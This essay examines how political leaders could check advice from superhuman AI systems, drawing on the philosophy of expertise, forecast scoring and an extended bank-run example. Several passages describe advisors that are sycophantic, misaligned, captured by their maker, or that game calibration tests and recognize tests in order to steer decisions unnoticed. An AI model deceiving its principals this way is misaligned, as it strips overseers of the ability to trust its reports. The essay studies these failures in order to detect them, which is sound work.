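# How leaders could verify that superhuman advice is correct and unbiased

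## The problem of trusting advice one cannot check

Superhuman advice rests on reasoning that no human expert could produce, or fully follow, in the time available. Political leaders have always relied on economists, generals and doctors who know more than they do, but a second economist could check the first one's work. When superhuman advice comes from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, no human expert could fully check it in time, so it is harder for a leader to know whether to trust it. Work on how a leader might still come to trust such advice, and with what justification, draws on the philosophy of expertise, research into forecasting, and AI safety, the technical field that tries to keep AI systems reliable and under human control.

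In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized bank is losing deposits on a Sunday evening faster than it can sell assets to pay them out. The finance minister has an AI advisor that reads the country's payment flows and the balance sheets of its banks. The advisor recommends that the state guarantee all bank deposits that night, with no upper limit. It puts the chance of a general run on the banks by Friday at 70 percent without the guarantee and 10 percent with it. The minister's staff can check parts of a two-page summary, but none of them can follow the full reasoning, and the banks open in eleven hours.

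An unlimited guarantee can stop a bank run at almost no cost, because savers who believe the promise leave their money where it is. But if the banks have made losses they will never recover, the government has agreed to pay for them, which can ruin the state. Whether the guarantee is wise therefore depends largely on whether the banks are insolvent or only short of cash. The staff cannot establish this by morning, though the advisor's output implies that the advisor can.

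The minister in this case is the principal, meaning the person who must decide and who asks for the advice.

### What the minister needs to know

"Is the advice right?" bundles together several questions, and evidence that answers one of them may be worthless for the next.

The most familiar concern is competence. An advisor may be superb at mathematics and at reading accounts but poor at predicting what frightened savers will do, since bank runs are rare and past ones happened under different rules and with slower payments. It may also have bad inputs tonight, because a bank that hides its losses from the supervisor also hides them from the supervisor's software. The minister wants evidence that the advisor is good at this kind of question, and a general reputation for brilliance is weak evidence of that.

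Another question is whether the advisor is honest, meaning that it reports what it believes. "Belief" here means the conclusion that the system's internal processing favors, which can differ from what its text says. Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so if a minister began the conversation by worrying about a run, the advisor may have predicted one just to agree.

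A competent advisor that reports its real conclusions may still be pursuing the wrong goal. The minister wants to protect savers and the public finances, but the advisor may recommend whatever best serves another goal, such as the survival of one particular bank. Its competence is then no reassurance, because a skilled advisor with the wrong goal will do more damage than a clumsy one.

These doubts compound. Suppose the minister is 90 percent sure that the advisor is competent on bank runs, 90 percent sure that it reports its real conclusion, and 90 percent sure that it serves the ministry's goals. If the doubts are independent, the minister can be only about 73 percent sure that all three are true.

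Even a competent and loyal advisor's advice rests partly on value judgments, which cannot be verified as facts. In *Machine Advisors*, a philosopher's study of language models as advisors to democratic assemblies, Špecián (2024) calls an "accuracy only" notion of advice misguided. An advisor has to condense a mass of information, prioritize some views over others and frame the result for a lay listener, and these choices involve values.

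In the bank case, let L be the harm of a general run and K the expected cost of the guarantee. On the advisor's figures, the guarantee cuts the chance of a run by 60 percentage points, so it is worth giving whenever K is less than 0.6 × L. The 60-point reduction is a factual claim, but comparing K with L is only partly a factual matter because the losses fall on different groups. K falls on taxpayers, and on the public later if banks take bigger risks because the state stands behind them. L falls on savers whose deposits exceed the ordinary insurance limit, and on workers whose employers cannot make payroll. Weighing one group's loss against another's is a political judgment, and making it is the minister's job. An advisor could be scrupulous about the 60 points and still decide the matter by weighing K against L without showing the minister how.

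By the same arithmetic, the minister doesn't need to be certain that the advisor is right before acting. Suppose the minister thinks there is only an even chance that the advisor's figures are sound, and that otherwise the guarantee would do nothing. The expected reduction is still 30 points, so the guarantee is worth issuing whenever K is below 0.3 × L. Waiting until Monday is also risky, and may be the worse choice.

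### Why the staff cannot simply redo the work

People ordinarily check a calculation by doing it again. The staff cannot do that in eleven hours, and more time would not necessarily help. If they could reproduce the reasoning, the advice would not be superhuman and the minister would have much less need of the machine. The minister could order the advisor to use only arguments that the staff can follow, but would then lose whatever the advisor can detect and the staff cannot, which was the reason for asking it.

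The two-page summary cannot replace the reasoning either, because it comes from the same system and may omit or misstate what drove the recommendation. Joanna Bryson, who writes on AI governance, describes a version of this problem with citations in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026). She observes that when a chatbot names a source, its user has no reason to believe the output came from that source. She recommends opening the source anyway to see whether it agrees with the claim. In the bank case, this would catch an invented statute or a misquoted balance sheet, but it would do little to catch a faulty inference drawn from thousands of documents at once.

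Leaders can verify advice and still need to trust it. Trusting advice means acting on it without having confirmed its content, but a leader can first verify it by collecting evidence that doesn't cover the whole content. Airline passengers cannot inspect the engines, and they board because inspectors outside the airline's control do. The minister can likewise check the advisor's earlier forecasts, single steps of tonight's argument, or how the makers built and tested the system. Each check gives the minister a reason to rely on the argument either more or less without reading the full chain of reasoning.

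In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber says that trust in AI advisors must be "well placed", based on their consistent use of reliable methods for working out what is true. Goldhaber is hopeful about such advisors and assumes they will produce good answers, but concedes that validating those answers may prove too hard. This concession matters more than the hope, because a good answer is of little use to a minister if nobody can tell it from a bad one.

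### Misaligned and captured advisors

An advisor can serve the wrong goal in two ways, and they call for different suspicions.

A misaligned advisor pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Suppose the developers trained the minister's system on past crises and rewarded the recommendations that officials later rated highly. Officials tend to favor interventions that visibly ended a panic, and they seldom penalize harm that appeared ten years later. A system trained this way could learn to favor whatever stops visible alarm, despite nearly any amount of hidden harm. It would recommend the guarantee tonight whether or not the banks were solvent.

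A captured advisor works as someone intended, but it serves a party other than the principal. Suppose the company that supplies the advisor keeps cash at the failing bank, far above the insured limit, and has adjusted the system to favor full protection of depositors. The advisor gives the same recommendation as before, word for word, but this time its maker would not consider the system defective.

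A minister can enlist the makers of a misaligned advisor in looking for the fault, because they would like to find it too. The makers of a captured advisor have every reason to obstruct the search, so their assurances count for very little. Špecián uses "misalignment" for any mismatch of goals and values between a model and its users, which covers both cases. A narrower definition that excludes capture is more practical for a politician, because it keeps in view whether the supplier intended the problem.

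An AI advisor could favor the company that makes it. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his scenarios of advanced AI, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An official deciding how to regulate Google or OpenAI consults ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes, and it recommends a rule that strongly favors OpenAI. Shulman remarks that the official might doubt whether to trust this advice. He still thinks that trustworthy AI advisors could have averted much of the damage of COVID-19.

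The official is right to doubt the recommendation. The favorable rule may be the best one, but the chatbot's text would look the same if it were not. Advice should persuade a reasonable listener only to the extent that the advisor would be more likely to give it if it were true than if it were false. If the chatbot would recommend light rules for its maker in every case, its recommendation gives the official no evidence about which rules are best. A recommendation of strict rules for OpenAI would be more informative, since the suspected bias runs the other way.

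Human advisors are also subject to bias. Špecián lists the pressures on them: interest groups with money for anyone who supports their agenda, peers who expect solidarity, and ideological commitments that turn advice into advocacy. Language models, on this account, have no career to advance, and their biases at least lack "strategic sensitivity" to financial and professional allegiances. The comparison is fair for the model itself but less reassuring about the firm behind it, which controls the training and has revenue, competitors and regulators. Goldhaber notes that many AI companies would have a strong incentive to push subtly against concerns about catastrophic risk from AI, and that all sorts of groups will want to say their AI is truthful. No register of interests lists the preferences a company has trained into a model, whereas a minister can ask a human economist who pays for the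 research and, in many countries, look up the answer.

### How far leaders already consult AI

Little of this depends on future technology. Current models have proved mathematical conjectures that human experts had tried and failed to prove for decades, and they complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Špecián's 2024 claim that language models could not do their own research is therefore out of date. Mathematics is also the easiest field to check, because a computer can go through a formal proof line by line. No such procedure exists for a claim about what savers will do on Monday morning, so it is much harder to tell whether the same models judge a banking crisis better than an experienced central banker does.

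Leaders consult AI advisors even when they cannot check the advice. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes an October 2026 TIME report that President Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, during a meeting with Musk in the Oval Office. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok reportedly answered that many would likely celebrate. The United States captured Maduro the next month, people celebrated in the streets, and Trump, according to officials, came away thinking Grok "ingenious". The account of the exchange rests on one unnamed official. If it is accurate, it shows how easily an advisor can earn a reputation, because Grok described Maduro as deeply unpopular and it took no superhuman insight to predict celebrations from that. The correct forecast also did not settle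 whether the operation was wise. Nothing in the report suggests that Grok's answer was slanted, but Trump was questioning the chatbot in its owner's presence.

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a scholar of crisis decisions and dean of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, took up the general problem in TIME a month later. In a passage that Columbia SIPA's *Keren Yarhi-Milo* quotes, she wrote that the choices in a crisis are never obvious and that one person alone carries the weight of the decision. "The tools we build should never let a president forget it," she added. A confident recommendation from a machine could make a president forget it, because following the recommendation may feel less like deciding than like accepting a finding. Sycophancy would make the recommendation even more welcome, and presidents may be more vulnerable to it than most people because they have won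 office by trusting their own judgment and have learned to suspect the motives of those who contradict them.

A South Korean journalist asked Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president with an AI assistant is still in control or merely endorsing its conclusions. She replied that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use", and that the more powerful leaders are, the more they need to be part of a network that holds power to account. She also warned about cybersecurity and espionage in important matters, which means that parties other than an advisor's maker might capture it. Her view of institutions is sound, but courts and parliaments mostly act after the event, and the finance minister has to decide before the banks open.

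AI adoption is uneven. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) wrote in September that if a revolution in automating white-collar work is under way, "you wouldn't know it at the Pentagon".

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, as reported in The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). The system has also served as an advisory member on the boards of federal bodies since January 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*. On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Adviser System for its own use. Al Amir, in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, describes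 32 specialized assistants that analyze policies and legislation, assess their likely impact, compare them with practice abroad and give recommendations. They are also to work with ministers around the clock, following up on decisions and how officials carry them out.

Sheikh Mohammed described the goal as a more efficient government "with faster and more accurate decisions". The Cabinet can measure the gain in speed within weeks, but it would have to know what the right decisions were to measure the gain in accuracy. On many policy questions, its ministers will be no more able to judge that than the finance minister with the two-page summary.

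## How non-experts can judge experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The finance minister has the same problem with economists, and philosophers still disagree about how far anyone can solve it.

### Relying on reasons one does not have

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) noted that he believed smoking causes lung cancer, and many other things, without having the evidence for them. He described these as cases where a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim. The layperson may know, for example, that the expert has spent years properly investigating the question. Hardwig thought this made the layperson's belief in the claim rational. But he held that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim, because they show only that the expert knows the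 subject, and the case for the claim is no stronger after the layperson hears the expert's opinion.

*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, a reply to Hardwig, rejects this last step and counts B's reasons as evidence for p. This seems right, because a competent economist seldom calls a sound bank insolvent, so the economist's verdict should make the minister more confident that the bank is insolvent. But Hardwig is still right that the minister's reasons depend entirely on the economist's, so if the economist has made a mistake, nothing the minister has will reveal it.

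Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that a rational layperson usually defers to experts. The main exception is that the layperson may refuse if they suspect the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can find the bias by testing the argument itself.

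According to Hardwig, a layperson who cannot rank disagreeing experts can only suspend belief or choose on some "admittedly nonrational basis". The minister must decide before the banks open in the morning, and so cannot suspend belief for long.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a novice can have reasons for choosing between experts who disagree. In his "novice/2-expert problem", a novice must decide which of two apparent experts is more credible, without time to become an expert first. A scientist can rate a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with what the scientist already knows, but a novice lacks that knowledge.

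Suppose the minister consults two experts about the failing bank. A former central banker says it is sound and only short of cash, while a university economist says it is insolvent. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help the minister choose between them: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" who judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

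An expert's arguments consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot determine. "These property loans will recover half their value" is esoteric for the minister. The novice can check exoteric statements, such as "the bank's largest borrower filed for bankruptcy on Friday".

Sometimes exoteric statements, which a non-expert can check, are enough. If the published accounts show that the bank has 8 billion in capital and has lent 30 billion to a borrower who can repay nothing, the minister can subtract and conclude that the bank is insolvent. Goldman calls this direct argumentative justification, in which the listener believes the conclusion because they can see that the premises are true and support it. This no longer works once the former central banker disputes what the loans are worth.

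The minister can still learn something from how the two people argue. In indirect argumentative justification, the listener infers from an expert's performance that this expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman gives the most weight to "dialectical superiority", in which one expert rebuts all of the other's evidence and the other never rebuts anything in return. For example, the economist might answer each point about the bank's collateral with figures while the former central banker only repeats that the bank is sound. The minister cannot judge the figures but can notice that only the economist has answered the other's points. Goldman considers this a fallible sign of expertise. He puts even less weight on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too.

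Agreement from other experts is additional evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief, even if he is usually right. Appraisals by meta-experts include degrees and professional licenses, which record that established members of a field once found someone competent.

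To illustrate interests and biases, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well, so the gap does not prove that funding biased the results. Even so, a reader who knows only who funded a study should give less weight to a favorable result if the funder was a drug company.

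Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. He argues that novices can use them even in fields where they can't judge answers themselves, because a statement that only experts can assess now may be one that anyone can check later. Only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up that day and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some way of knowing that onlookers lack. Successful repairs are similar evidence. A novice can't say which of a thousand adjustments will fix an air conditioner but can feel whether the room gets cooler, and a guess would rarely pick the right adjustment.

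### Anderson's confidence and Levy's objection

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, extended this approach to whole electorates. Citizens cannot check the science behind technical policies, which raises doubt about whether they can meaningfully consent to those policies. Anderson argues that they can still judge whom to believe. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to researchers whose findings the rest of the field builds on. She says citizens should also look for signs of dishonesty, failure to respond to criticism, and consensus among trustworthy experts.

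Some of these checks need little knowledge of the subject. In one of her examples, a denier of evolution says there are no fossils of intermediate forms between species. A paleontologist replies with a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A reader who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered.

Anderson applied her criteria to global warming and found this "easy for anyone of ordinary education with access to the Web". Yet American public opinion lagged well behind the scientific consensus. She looked for the causes in the country's political culture and proposed democratic reforms.

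Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, explains the gap differently. He accepts that the criteria are the right ones and that people on all sides already use them. But he argues that using them well takes expertise that novices lack, so the criteria fail when novices need them most. He argues this for each source in turn.

He expects a well-prepared debater's arguments to outshine those of a genuine expert who lacks debating skill. A German television debate from January 2019, which Grundmann describes in a handbook chapter also titled *Experts*, supports this. The question was whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars harm people at levels near the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, was quick-witted and made the commonsense point that smokers inhale vastly more of the gas and do not die within months. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann answered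 awkwardly, with numbers and references to countless studies. Köhler came across as slightly more convincing, but Wichmann was the one who researched nitrogen oxides, and most scientists in the field agreed with him.

Consensus is easier to observe than skill in argument, and Levy agrees that it is real evidence. But shrewd dissenters concede that the majority is against them and attribute the consensus to groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other. Scientists rightly rely on each other a great deal. A biologist, for example, takes much of evolutionary theory on trust. Only someone who knows the field can tell when reasonable deference has become groupthink.

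A novice who relies on meta-experts, people who assess other experts, must still decide which meta-experts to trust. Credentials may not settle the matter, since long disputes tend to have impressive ones on both sides. Climate skeptics, for example, could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Both sides also have incentives that could bias them, since mainstream scientists need grants and want prestige, and a novice can't see which side's incentives distort more.

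Levy uses the example of a mechanic to show the limits of track records. If the new brake pads work, the customer can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In public policy, even experts may disagree about what happened. Levy cites one study that attributes more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the 2008 recession, alongside evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions.

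Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts rely on their own judgment to settle questions in someone else's field, where they are usually much less reliable than in their own. Levy argues that a novice who picks a winner between experts is doing the same thing with even less preparation, and that knowing this should undermine the novice's confidence in the result. The criteria can, however, extend trust the novice already has. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people they certify, while a climate skeptic who checks credentials just the same way will trust different people, because the skeptic started out trusting different institutions. Hardwig anticipated part of this when he wrote that checking experts through other experts "only extended and refined" his reliance on them.

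Levy would therefore change novices' surroundings instead of giving them advice. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew sellers, trade associations and government rules partly replaced personal reputation. He wants equivalents for information, so that signs of trustworthiness match reliability more closely.

### How far the objection reaches

Levy's case is most convincing for long-running disputes. He remarks that if a track record could settle such a dispute, people would already have used it. That is plausible for climate change, where both sides have had decades to look, but much less so for a new advisor whose record nobody has examined. The minister might learn a lot from a few hours of checking that record.

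Levy also underrates Goldman's eclipse example. The people of Santa Fe can see whether the sky goes dark as predicted without trusting anyone, so an astronomer who is repeatedly right can earn trust from people who began with none. Levy grants that some track records are this easy to check, and if they are, not all trust is an extension of earlier trust. Trust can then spread the way Levy describes, from a few experts who have proved themselves to the people they train and vouch for, which supports Goldman's view.

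It is less clear how much this foundation can support. Grundmann points out that many fields make few predictions, and that scientists confirm many predictions in laboratories, where laypeople can't follow the work. He also argues that appealing to consensus is circular, because novices have to know who the experts are before counting them. His solution is to treat membership in a properly working science as the basic sign of expertise, which laypeople should stop relying on if they find fraud or suppressed competition. This is sensible advice, but laypeople usually learn of fraud from a journalist or another scientist, so Levy's objection still applies.

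A novice may be able to make a decision without settling the experts' dispute, though Levy writes as if the novice had to settle it. If the advisor's figures have a 50 percent chance of being sound, the guarantee's expected benefit is 0.3 × L, which is less than its cost of 0.35 × L, so the minister should refuse it. If evidence about the advisor raises that chance to 65 percent, the expected benefit rises to 0.39 × L, and the minister should issue the guarantee without having settled any question in banking theory.

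Evidence about an advisor justifies a change in trust only if it would have looked different with a bad advisor. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013), a guide for Australian parliamentarians, turns criteria like Goldman's into five questions and argues that they are more reliable in combination. This is true if bad experts who pass one check tend to fail another. But a wealthy interest group can pay for debate coaching, well-credentialed allies and friendly research all at once, and a minister would then count one purchase as three pieces of evidence. The cost of faking each sign therefore matters.

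### When the expert is a machine

An AI system can easily produce most of the outward signs of expertise. A language model learns from experts' writing, so it can reproduce their vocabulary and careful qualifications whether or not it has their judgment. But the minister's staff can do things with an AI advisor that they couldn't do with a human economist. They can copy it, run it again on the same question and, if its maker allows, have specialists inspect its internal workings. These differences affect each of Goldman's sources in a different way.

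Arguments are much less useful for judging a language model than for judging a person. Goldman was already wary of smooth replies from people, and he cites a warning that demeanor is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it. Language models produce smooth replies with ease. Dialectical superiority also becomes weaker evidence, because a system that always produces some rebuttal will never look like the fossil denier. The staff can measure how bad the problem is by giving a fresh copy the same data and telling it to argue against the guarantee. If the second case looks as strong to them as the first, they can't rely on their sense of what makes a strong case here. A more ambitious version of this test is to have two systems argue against each other before a judge.

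A thousand copies of one model are much like the guru's followers, so their agreement is about as much evidence as one opinion. Rerunning the advisor is more useful for finding disagreement. If it recommends the guarantee when the bank's figures come in one order and opposes it when they come in another, its answer depends on something other than the state of the banks. Models from different companies are a better source of second opinions, though they may share training data and therefore mistakes.

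Appraisal by meta-experts could improve more than any other source of evidence, but the minister would still have to trust the appraisers. A degree shows an employer that a person once satisfied some examiners, whereas examiners of an AI system can test the same system that will give the advice, on far more cases than any person could sit through. However, Grundmann's basic sign of expertise is missing, because open competition among scientists selects the members of a science, while a company decides by itself when its model is ready for release. If the advice is superhuman, no human examiner can mark the hardest answers, and an AI examiner would itself need to be examined.

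An AI system's interests are harder to look up than a person's, but easier to test. If the question is about a failing bank, for example, the staff can change the bank's name, keep every figure the same and see whether the recommendation changes. A human advisor would remember the first version of the question, but a fresh copy of the system would not. The test is weaker if the system can recognize it as a test.

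Track records remain the hardest sign of expertise to fake, because they depend on how events turn out. Levy mentions ChatGPT as a case where anyone can observe success, since a chatbot that breaks down produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But an advisor that is working properly can still give well-written, wrong advice about the banks, so its track record has to consist of claims that later events confirm or refute.

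An exact copy of a model has all the abilities of the original, so the minister can judge one copy by how another has performed. With human experts, Goldman could infer only that an expert's students probably share some of the expert's skill. The minister's inference fails if the maker has updated the model, which may happen without the minister noticing. The staff could also test tonight's advisor on hundreds of past banking crises before the banks open. But the model may have learned from its training data how those crises ended, in which case a perfect score would show only that it had memorized the outcomes.

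## Track records and what they can show

The finance ministry could build a usable track record by asking the advisor for probabilities of future events, since the advisor can't have memorized their outcomes. The staff then need enough forecasts and a way to grade them.

### How to score a forecast

The most common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose the advisor estimated at the start of a month how likely each of four banks was to need an emergency loan by the end of it.

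| Bank | Forecast | Needed a loan? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | Yes (1) | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2 | No (0) | 0.04 |
| D | 0.6 | No (0) | 0.36 |

The advisor's average is 0.50 / 4 = 0.125. Someone who knew nothing and always answered 50 percent would score 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Suppose the advisor's real estimate for a bank is 70 percent. If it reports 70 percent, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 90 percent, its expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome rather than its square, an advisor that believed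 70 percent would expect a lower penalty for reporting 100 percent (0.30) than for reporting 70 percent (0.42).

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from a forecaster that is trying to score well. Developers can give a model something like that aim by training it on the score. But a captured advisor could still exaggerate on the one question its maker cares about. If it believes the probability is 70 percent and reports 90, its expected Brier penalty on that question rises by 0.04. Over a record of 1,000 forecasts, this raises the average penalty by 0.00004, which nobody would notice.

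Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005 and found them poorly calibrated. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65 percent chance, but those scenarios came true 15 percent of the time, while pessimists gave bleak ones a 70 percent chance and they came true 12 percent of the time.

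Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. Suppose it rains exactly every other day. A forecaster who always gives a 50 percent chance of rain is perfectly calibrated. Another who says 10 percent before every dry day and 90 percent before every wet one is imperfectly calibrated but far more useful for planning. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.01 for the second, because it measures how informative forecasts are as well as how calibrated they are. Some specialists in expert judgment dislike the score because it combines these two qualities in one number.

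### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose the minister wants to know whether the advisor gets 80 percent of yes-or-no questions about banks right, or only 70 percent. The staff want at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a 70 percent advisor, and at least an 80 percent chance of accepting an 80 percent one. The standard formula for the number of questions is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 119,

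where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two error rates. The pass mark is about 92 right answers out of 119. If the staff wanted to tell 75 percent from 70 percent instead, they would need about 500 questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about banks in a crisis are related, because if one large bank fails, many forecasts about its creditors go wrong together. Suppose the advisor makes 20 forecasts in each crisis and the correlation between any two of its results is 0.3. Those 20 forecasts carry about as much information as three independent ones. The minister would need about 40 crises to get the equivalent of 119 independent forecasts, and most finance ministers face at most one general bank run.

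One crisis reveals very little about an advisor's accuracy. If the minister issues the guarantee and no run follows, the advisor's forecast of a 10 percent chance of a run scores an excellent 0.01. A worse advisor that said 30 percent would have scored 0.09, which also looks good. Nobody can score the advisor's other forecast, a 70 percent chance of a run with no guarantee, because the minister issued one.

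Smaller samples can still expose gross incompetence. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes a method that scores experts on about ten questions from their own field whose true answers are known. For each question, the expert gives a range that should contain the true answer 90 percent of the time. A well-calibrated expert would miss six or more of ten independent questions only about once in 7,000 tries. So a ministry could reject a wildly overconfident advisor after an afternoon's testing, though it could not tell a good advisor from a very good one.

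### Passing a test without knowing the subject

Even a very large record can mislead if the forecaster knows how the staff will grade it. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever the weather does. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) calls such a forecaster a charlatan.

Foster and Vohra explain the result as a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather and tries to make the forecaster look badly calibrated. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain, round it slightly and be well calibrated. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, shows that the order of announcement doesn't matter in a game like this if both players may randomize. The forecaster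 therefore has a randomized strategy that works without Nature's announcement. The forecaster must randomize because Nature could otherwise predict each forecast and send rain whenever the forecast was below 50 percent.

A stricter examiner might look for patterns. Suppose the weather always alternates between two wet days and two dry days, and the forecaster says 50 percent every day. These forecasts match the frequency of rain overall, on odd days and on even days, but the forecaster still says 50 percent after two dry days, when it always rains. The examiner could check those days separately. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can still eventually pass any list of such checks, even one containing every check a computer program could perform.

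Sandroni's 2003 theorem applies to more than calibration tests. If a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts, and someone who knows the true probabilities would pass it with, say, 95 percent probability, then someone who knows nothing about the subject can also pass it with 95 percent probability, whatever the outcomes. Keeping the test secret does not prevent this, because the forecaster can treat an unknown test as a random mixture of known ones.

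These theorems rely on strong assumptions. They assume that the examiner knows nothing in advance about how the events arise, but a ministry knows a good deal about banks. If the examiner can assume that a forecaster could eventually learn the pattern from data, there are tests that only informed forecasters pass. The theorems also allow the ignorant forecaster unlimited computing power. In 2009, Fortnow and Vohra described a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, a task thought to be so hard that commercial encryption relies on its difficulty. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be skeptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test, as could happen if a ministry used a spreadsheet to check a superhuman advisor.

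An advisor that knows the subject well and has a stake in the decision is a more realistic danger than one that knows nothing about banks and games calibration tests. Suppose half the country's banks have an 80 percent chance of trouble and the others have a 20 percent chance. The minister reserves rescue money for any bank whose risk is at least 50 percent, and the advisor's maker wants every bank on the list. The advisor can report 50 percent for all of them. Half the banks do get into trouble, so its calibration is perfect, and the minister reserves money for twice as many banks as honest forecasts would have justified. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) proves more generally that an expert can pass a calibration test with forecasts that are right on average but less informative than truthful ones.

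The vague forecasts would get a worse Brier score than honest ones, 0.25 instead of 0.16. But the staff would have no reason to think 0.25 was bad unless they knew that 0.16 was possible. They could learn that from a rival forecaster who achieved it.

### Comparing several forecasters

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, if one of them does. The test compares the probabilities each expert gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster always puts 80 percent on one side of a yes-or-no question, while another always says 50 percent. If the first forecaster's favored side comes up on 16 of 20 questions, the outcomes were about 47 times (1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴) as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the second's. This takes far fewer questions than the 119 in the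 earlier calculation because these forecasters' probabilities differ much more than those of the two advisors.

Testing a forecaster alongside an informed rival helps because an ignorant forecaster can prepare for a test but not for what the rival will say. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses this in a "cross-calibration" test, which checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. If one expert keeps forecasting a 70 percent chance of rain on days when another forecasts 20 percent, at least one of them will fail, because it cannot rain on both 70 percent and 20 percent of those days. An expert who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass, whatever the others do. Ignorant experts fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

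Both results require an informed expert among the candidates. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2009 that when none of the candidates knows the truth, each can produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test meant to pick out one who does. Feinberg and Stewart offer a version that several ignorant experts cannot all manipulate at once, but it also fails some informed experts. The ignorant forecaster must also be unable to work out the rival's forecasts in advance, because otherwise the comparison is another known test. Two copies of the same advisor would break this condition.

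Contracts might separate informed experts from uninformed ones faster than scores do. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras, 2019) describes a tester who pits competing forecasts against each other and offers a contract that only informed experts will accept. This works even with a single event, so it could suit a minister who will see only one bank run. But it relies on an uninformed expert's fear of losing to an informed one, and it is unclear what an AI advisor would fear losing. The minister could offer the contract to the advisor's maker, which does care about money, but the maker might accept a loss to get the decision it wanted.

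### AI forecasters against people in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Its questions are about events that have not yet happened when the forecasters answer. Some questions come from data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms.

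In an earlier round, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the data in July 2026 no longer showed a clear difference between the superforecasters and several AI systems. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often need judgment about one-off events.

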